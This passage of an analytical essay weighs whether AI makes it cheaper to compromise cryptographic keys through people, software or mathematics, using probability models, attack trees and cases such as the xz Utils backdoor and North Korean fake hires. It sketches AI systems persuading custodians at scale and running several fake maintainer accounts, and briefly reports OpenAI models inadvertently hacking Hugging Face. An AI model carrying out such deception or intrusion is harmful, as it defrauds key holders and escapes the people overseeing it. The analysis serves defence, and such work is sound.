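Manipulative tactics added little. In the policy conversations, the instructions raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more effective. The instructions helped on only some measures in the other two areas. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, warns that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Participants also weren't asked to reveal a secret or break an employer's rule.

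### Is a modest advantage enough?

An attacker who wants a false certificate can approach staff at any CA that browsers trust. Suppose 500 people could each issue one, and each has a 0.2% chance of yielding to a human attacker. An attacker who could try all of them would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one to yield. An AI that raised each person's chance of yielding to 0.6% and tried all 500 would have about a 95% chance.

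Quorums also magnify small gains. Doubling the chance of compromising each custodian from 5% to 10% raises the chance of defeating a 3-of-7 rule from 0.4% to 2.6%. On this view, an AI needs only to be slightly more convincing than a human and able to contact everyone who might help.

These figures leave out people who report the approach. Suppose the attacker contacts staff one at a time, a share r of those who refuse report it, and the first report ends the campaign. The attacker then has to find someone who yields before anyone reports, and the chance of that is about:

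p / (p + r(1 − p))

If 10% of those who refuse report the attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being reported is about 2% when p, the chance that any one person complies, is 0.2%, and about 6% when p is 0.6%. For an even chance, p would have to be about 9%. Getting more staff to report suspicious requests could therefore matter more than making each of them slightly harder to fool.

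An AI could escape this limit by contacting all 500 people at once, because the first report would come too late to warn the others. Few human groups could do that with a separate, well-researched story for each person. A delay before a request takes effect would make reports useful again, as long as CAs shared them quickly. An employee at one CA who recognised the fraud could then stop someone at another from completing it.

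There are reasons to doubt that superhuman persuasion would add much. Many custodians have no reason to help a thief, and fear of prison restrains others who might be tempted. Fixed procedures limit even those who are willing. For example, a single IANA crypto officer cannot make the root key sign anything. A story that works once may also fail after the victim's colleagues hear about it.

Motives and fear restrain only people who know they are doing wrong. Neither would have stopped Bybit's executives, who thought they were approving a routine transfer. An AI would therefore probably gain more from impersonating people custodians trust than from talking custodians into a crime.

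Some people can be recruited with just an offer, as C&M's developer was. An AI that could discreetly approach thousands of employees would find such people faster than a human could.

### Buying a certificate authority

An attacker can also try to control the organisation that holds the key. Organisational reach is the ability to found, buy, staff or patiently infiltrate such organisations. Once the attacker has control, the organisation's owners or senior staff can give custodians instructions that look like ordinary work.

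In November 2015 the Chinese CA WoSign bought StartCom, an Israeli CA known for its free certificates. Browsers trusted both. Mozilla's rules required CAs to disclose a change of ownership, but neither company did. Outsiders traced the sale through company records, and WoSign acknowledged it only in September 2016.

By then Mozilla was investigating WoSign for backdating certificates to avoid a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. It found that StartCom had started using WoSign's systems and backdated certificates too. Mozilla, Google and Apple stopped trusting new certificates from both companies, and StartCom later closed. Nobody showed that WoSign had bought StartCom to attack anyone, but for about ten months the people who ran the root programmes did not know who controlled one of the CAs on their lists.

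TrustCor, a CA registered in Panama, raised doubts about who had been behind it all along. In November 2022 the *Washington Post* reported research by Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, who study privacy in phone apps. Corporate records showed that TrustCor shared officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had paid app developers to include code that collected users' data. Other records linked Measurement Systems to Packet Forensics, an American company that sold interception equipment to government agencies.

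TrustCor denied wrongdoing, and nobody produced a false certificate it had issued, but Mozilla and Microsoft stopped trusting its new certificates within weeks. Mozilla decided that the risk of keeping TrustCor on its list outweighed the benefit to users, and it did not have to prove that the company worked for a government.

### Getting hired under a false name

North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers with foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the government. They apply with stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the country where they claim to live receives the company's laptop and keeps it switched on so the worker can control it from abroad.

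In July 2025 a US court sentenced one such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, her operation used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

Ordinary hiring checks can miss these workers. In 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training, interviewed an applicant four times by video and ran a background check before hiring him as a software engineer. He was using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The company discovered the fraud when malware began loading on the laptop it had sent him.

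Some of the workers have used their jobs to steal cryptocurrency. In a US indictment made public in June 2025, prosecutors accused four North Koreans of taking more than $900,000 from two companies that had hired members of the group as developers. One had recommended another for a job. The two alleged thefts took place in early 2022, after the workers had earned their employers' trust and access to company funds.

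### Two years of useful work on xz Utils

Much of the world's software depends on small projects that volunteers maintain. One is xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending it improvements. In 2022 other accounts, with almost no history elsewhere, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and worked on the project unpaid. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and by March 2023 was publishing new versions.

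In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a back door. On some systems the back door altered OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to servers remotely, so that anyone with the attackers' private key could run commands on the server. An intruder could then have copied any keys stored in ordinary files and sent requests to any HSM that accepted the server's commands.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the back door on 29 March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the code had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most companies use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the accounts that pressed Collin belonged to the same people, though many investigators suspect they did.

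### What each method required

The table treats TrustCor as if the suspicions about it were true.

| Case | Persuasion | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartCom | Only what it took to agree a sale | The purchase price | Little |
| TrustCor | Satisfying auditors and root programmes | The cost of running a CA | Probably years |
| North Korean workers | Job interviews and references | Little, since employers paid them | Months or more |
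| xz Utils | Pressure on one tired volunteer | Perhaps the wages of a small team | About 2 years and 4 months |

None of these cases required exceptional persuasion. WoSign's took money, and Jia Tan's took patience and enough skill to be useful. The people who let the attackers in mostly made reasonable decisions, such as hiring a competent engineer or accepting help from someone who had done good work for a year.

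AI would probably make the biggest difference to methods that take time. A human team has to choose a few projects and spend years on them. An AI system that writes good code could contribute to hundreds of projects at once under different names, and abandon those where nobody gave it more responsibility. The North Korean operation already uses AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that workers with limited technical skills and English had relied on its model Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs.

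Buying a CA alone would be harder for an AI, because it takes money, a legal owner and people who can answer to auditors. A government or company using the AI could supply all of these. But buying a CA is less useful than it was in 2015, because major browsers now require public logging and the new owner could lose the business when someone noticed a false certificate. The owner might accept that loss to reach one important target.

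Employers can make false identities harder to use by requiring new staff to collect their laptops and show their documents in person. This would have stopped a worker in North Korea from using an address in Arizona, unless an accomplice went in his place. Employers can also delay giving new staff access to keys, but the xz attackers showed that they could wait a long time.

Part of the xz attack was in the package that Jia Tan released but missing from the project's public source code. Linux distributors that built xz directly from the public code would have left that part out, and the back door would not have worked. Requiring a second maintainer to approve every change would also help, but only if the two maintainers are different people. In the North Korean case, one infiltrator helped another get hired at one of the companies, and a single AI system could run both maintainers' accounts.

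## Is human custody the cheapest route?

An AI system good at persuading custodians might also be good at finding flaws in their software or in the mathematics behind their keys. An attacker with such a system would use whichever route took the fewest resources, and that depends on the target.

### Attack trees

One way to compare routes is an attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways to reach it branch out below. If any one branch is enough, the goal costs as much as the cheapest branch, but if the attacker needs every branch, their costs add up. For example, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to get the owner to say it aloud and also listen in.

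In Schneier's example, which uses made-up prices, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the employer raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the thief pays thugs $60,000 to threaten them instead. The pay rise therefore adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of robbing the safe.

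The prices also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, points out that such estimates usually assume the attacker hires other people. For a skilled attacker who works alone, time may be a better measure. An AI system that can do the research, write the code and make the phone calls would replace several people's wages with the cost of computing.

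### A tree for a company's decryption key

Suppose an attacker has copied a company's encrypted backups and needs the key, which the company keeps in an HSM. The prices below are invented to show how the tree works.

```
Decrypt the backups: $10,000 (cheapest branch)
|
|-- People: $10,000 (cheapest branch)
|   |-- Deceive the help desk: $10,000 (sum)
|   |   |-- Research an administrator: $2,000
|   |   |-- Get a reset by phone: $3,000
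|   |   `-- Use the account unnoticed: $5,000
|   |-- Bribe an administrator: $50,000
|   `-- Threaten an administrator: $60,000
|
|-- Software: $150,000 (sum)
|   |-- Find a flaw in the backup server: $100,000
|   `-- Write a program to exploit it: $50,000
|
`-- Mathematics: more than anyone can pay
```

If the company's software enforces a call-back and a second approval, a reset might cost the attacker $100,000 instead of $3,000. The attacker would then bribe an administrator for $50,000. But if AI cut the total cost of the software branch to $8,000, the attacker would choose that branch, even with no further change at the help desk.

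A longer key would change nothing in this tree. Schneier found the same for PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about choosing between 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys, when an attacker could install a program to record their typing much more easily than break either key.

### A tree for a false certificate

To pose as the bank, an attacker needs a certificate that browsers accept, the matching private key, and a way to divert the bank's customers. Diverting them costs the same however the attacker gets the certificate, so it raises the total cost without changing which route is cheapest.

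```
Pose as bank.example (both needed)
|
|-- Divert customers' traffic
|
`-- Get a certificate and its private key (any one)
    |-- People: bribe a CA employee            logged
    |-- People: trick the DNS provider         logged
    |-- Software: take over a CA's system      logged
    |-- Software: copy the bank's own key      not logged
    |-- Mathematics: work out a CA's key       logged
    `-- Mathematics: work out the bank's key   not logged
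```

The branches marked "logged" create a new certificate, which the major browsers accept only if it comes with timestamps from public logs. The other two use the bank's genuine certificate, so a monitor of those logs would see nothing new. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore pay more for the bank's own key than for a false certificate. A mathematical method that could recover the logs' private keys would also let the attacker forge the timestamps.

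The branches are less separate than they look in the tree. Anyone could work out eMudhra's private keys in under a second, but only because people had made a mistake at a key ceremony.

### The case that people are cheapest

Someone has to be able to restore access when an employee loses a password or a key, so a company can never remove people from its attack tree. It can't protect its staff against impostors the way it patches software, with one fix sent to every machine, and new employees who haven't heard the last impostor's story arrive every month. An attacker whose approach fails at one company can try it again at the next.

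Prices in real cases can also be very low, as with the login sold at C&M. AI should make this route even cheaper, because it can research and talk to thousands of targets at almost no cost.

This argument relies heavily on past cases, and for most of the period they cover, only scarce and expensive experts could find serious software flaws. Targeting people may have been the cheapest route because finding those flaws cost so much. Many of the attacks, including the one on Bybit, also needed both deception and malicious code.

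### The case that software is cheaper

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

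A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their view that AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more attackers. Some signatories sell security products or AI models, but real intrusions had already happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

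An attacker can also install a copy of the target's program on a private computer and attack it as often as they like. The target won't learn of the failed attempts, whereas a custodian who refuses a bribe may call the police after the first one. Once the attacker finds a flaw, they can use it against everyone who runs the same program, as the Chainflip thief did.

Attackers take a risk when they use the flaw on a real target, since a failed attempt can crash a server or set off an alert. Defenders can also run the same AI systems on their own code and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, as the open letter points out. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly each organisation installs updates. A remote attacker cannot exploit flaws in an HSM that is switched off and locked in a safe.

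### The case that mathematics may become cheap

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds them can calculate the private key. Finding them is easy for 3,233, which is 53 × 61, but the work grows steeply with the length of the number.

On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored a 270-digit (896-bit) challenge number with Claude's help and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about half a million dollars, but Ivezic (2026) says in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle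 machines. The factorization was the second record in 16 days.

Neither record makes it feasible to factor a 2,048-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such attacks, estimates that this would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That would be about a trillion GPU-years. The site attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering rather than a new method.

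Older 1,024-bit RSA keys are in more danger. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor these keys and forge signatures with less computation (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Forgery can still be slow. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes a demonstration that took 1,380 years of processor-core time, spread over five months. The demonstration worked only on signatures without the usual formatting and did not reveal the private key.

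AI has also found better mathematical attacks. Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. The work on HAWK took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

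### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software update can't fix them without changing the algorithm. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

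OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms affected by their nonpublic research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Outsiders therefore can't estimate what it would cost to attack the algorithms directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that talk of "cracked" encryption is wrong, as far as anyone outside knows.

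Two days before the statement, Google announced that it plans to have Chrome stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve for signatures, from 15 March 2027. Visitors to websites whose certificates depend on such keys will then see a full-page warning. Google cited "increased urgency" but did not connect the decision to the unpublished weaknesses, and no public source shows that those weaknesses concern P-256. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Mozilla announced on the same day that it would also move away from the curve.

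The plan gives website operators just over three months. In *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, Pogorelec (2026) advises them to check every CA key in their certificate's chain, including those of intermediates. Google also wants websites to replace their own P-256 keys and to agree on session keys with a hybrid method that combines an elliptic curve with the post-quantum method ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both, so an attack tree adds together the effort that each requires.

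### How far experts expect AI to get

Cryptographers disagree about how much better AI will get at breaking ciphers. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University thinks it could vastly outperform people on both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, is more optimistic about the ciphers because cryptographers design them with large safety margins.

Schneier nevertheless expects public-key methods to be easier to break than symmetric ciphers. Public-key methods rely on mathematical structure that a very capable mathematician could exploit, whereas symmetric ciphers mix data in deliberately messy ways. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), he considers new lattice methods such as ML-KEM more exposed than RSA because researchers have studied them for less time. He also quotes Moxie Marlinspike's argument that factoring may remain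 hard for AI. AI often makes progress by connecting distant fields, but factoring is so famous that a specialist in almost any field would already have noticed a connection to it.

Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that AI is learning to attack ciphers at a good time, because the world is choosing replacements for the old ones and AI can expose bad candidates before anyone depends on them. Green says this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that public-key cryptography relies on.

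Key custodians would still matter even if public-key encryption were broken. Schneier suggests that people could fall back on symmetric encryption, with each pair of users getting pieces of a session key from, say, five separate key servers. An attacker could bribe or deceive the staff who ran those servers, and Diffie's objection that a central office is open to burglary and subpoena would also apply. If symmetric ciphers failed too, only one-time pads would remain. These are random keys as long as the messages, and Schneier considers their custody a much harder problem than designing a cipher. Easy mathematical attacks would therefore give attackers less reason to target people in today's systems, but the systems that replaced them would rely more on people.

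### Comparing the three routes

| | People | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Often little: about $2,700 for the C&M login | Falling as AI does the searching | About 30 GPU-years for an 896-bit RSA key, out of reach at 2,048 bits |
| Time | Minutes for a reset, months for an inside job | Unpredictable to find a flaw, often seconds to use it | Ten days for RSA-896, unknown for the unpublished weaknesses |
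| Scale | A separate approach to each person | Every machine that runs the flawed version | Potentially every key of one type, with some work for each |
| Risk of exposure | Anyone approached may report it | Low in rehearsal, higher in use | Almost none until the attacker uses the key |
| Undoing the damage | Cancel the login or reverse the reset | Correct the flaw and replace the keys | Replace the algorithm everywhere |

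Some attackers care more about avoiding exposure than about saving money. A government that wants to read a rival's messages for ten years would pay far more for a route that nobody can report, and might prefer a mathematical method even if a bribe cost a thousandth as much. An extortionist reveals the intrusion anyway, so a cheap phone call to a help desk works well.

The last row covers only how the victim can shut the attacker out. If the attacker has already decrypted files, the victim can't make them secret again, whichever route the attacker took. A delay can sometimes stop a stolen payment, as in the wallet that Swambo designed.

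A mathematical break does the most lasting damage to secrecy, because it also exposes traffic recorded years earlier. Forward secrecy doesn't help, since the attacker can calculate each connection's temporary keys from the recorded exchange.

### How reporting changes the odds

The risk of exposure can outweigh a large advantage in persuasion. Suppose an attacker needs three of seven custodians and approaches them one after another. Each agrees with probability 0.5, and each one who refuses reports the approach with probability 0.5. The first report ends the attack. These figures are illustrative.

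Each approach then has a 50% chance of agreement, a 25% chance of a silent refusal and a 25% chance of a report. The attacker succeeds by getting three agreements with no more than four silent refusals along the way. If j is the number of silent refusals, the chance of success is:

P = sum from j = 0 to 4 of C(j + 2, j) × 0.5^3 × 0.25^j

The first term is 12.5%, the chance that the first three custodians all agree. The later terms add 9.4%, 4.7%, 2.0% and 0.7%, which gives the attacker about a 29% chance of success. Without any reporting, that chance would be 77%.

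| Share of refusals that custodians report | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 15% |

If half of the custodians who refuse report the attacker, having more custodians to approach barely helps. An unlimited supply would raise the attacker's chance of success only from 29% to 30%, because someone usually reports the attacker before the extra custodians are of any use. Better persuasion helps much more, and would raise the chance to about 56% if each custodian agreed with probability 0.7.

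If the attacker approaches all seven custodians at once, reports come too late and the chance of success returns to 77%. If the key's owner imposes a delay during which any report can stop the key from being used, the simultaneous attack succeeds only about 13% of the time, because every custodian who refuses has a chance to report it.

Real custodians may report less often than the model assumes. Some people who refuse a bribe will stay silent to avoid trouble, and a report achieves nothing if the person who receives it misjudges it, as Cloudflare's staff did with the Fina certificates. The model also leaves out people who are deceived, as Bybit's signers were, and so see nothing to refuse or report.

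### The cheapest route for each target

Deception or violence is probably the cheapest way to rob someone who keeps the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker has to trick or coerce only one person, because no colleague has to approve the transfer. If the victim refuses and calls the police, a remote fraudster can move on to the next name on a leaked list. AI makes remote fraud cheaper, but it does little for a robber who has to go to the victim's house. An attacker who doesn't care whose money they steal may do better by exploiting a flaw in a popular wallet app.

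People are also likely to be the cheapest route into a company whose help desk can reset an administrator's account, but the gap may be small. Software flaws accounted for nearly three times as many of Mandiant's cases in 2025 as phone deception did. These counts don't show which cost less per success, but they suggest that software was already a practical route before the latest models. If a company enforces call-backs and a second approval, attackers will probably turn to its unpatched software or its suppliers. Updating software quickly won't stop callers from taking over accounts if the help desk resets them on request.

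An attacker who wants a false certificate would usually do better to deceive someone at the domain's DNS provider than to corrupt a CA employee. The CA then issues the certificate in good faith. This works for only a limited time against a bank that monitors public certificate logs, so it is better suited to collecting passwords over a day than to spying over a year. A spy would rather copy the private key from the bank's server, where AI's skill with software matters more than its skill with people. Being able to calculate the key would be better still, because the bank would have no intrusion to discover.

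A guarded quorum of key custodians is the hardest target for persuasion, since the attacker needs several people and any of them may report the attempt. It is easier to attack something the custodians all rely on, such as the website that misled Bybit's signers or the script for a key ceremony. AI that finds software flaws is therefore a greater threat to a quorum than AI that persuades people, unless persuasion gets the attacker into the company that supplies the software.

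Mathematical attacks matter most for keys that are well protected in every other way. Anyone can get the DNS root's public key, so a practical way of calculating the private key from it would bypass the safes, smartcards and witnesses. IANA would have to change the algorithm, since adding custodians would not prevent such an attack, and ICANN does not expect to finish that change until 2030.
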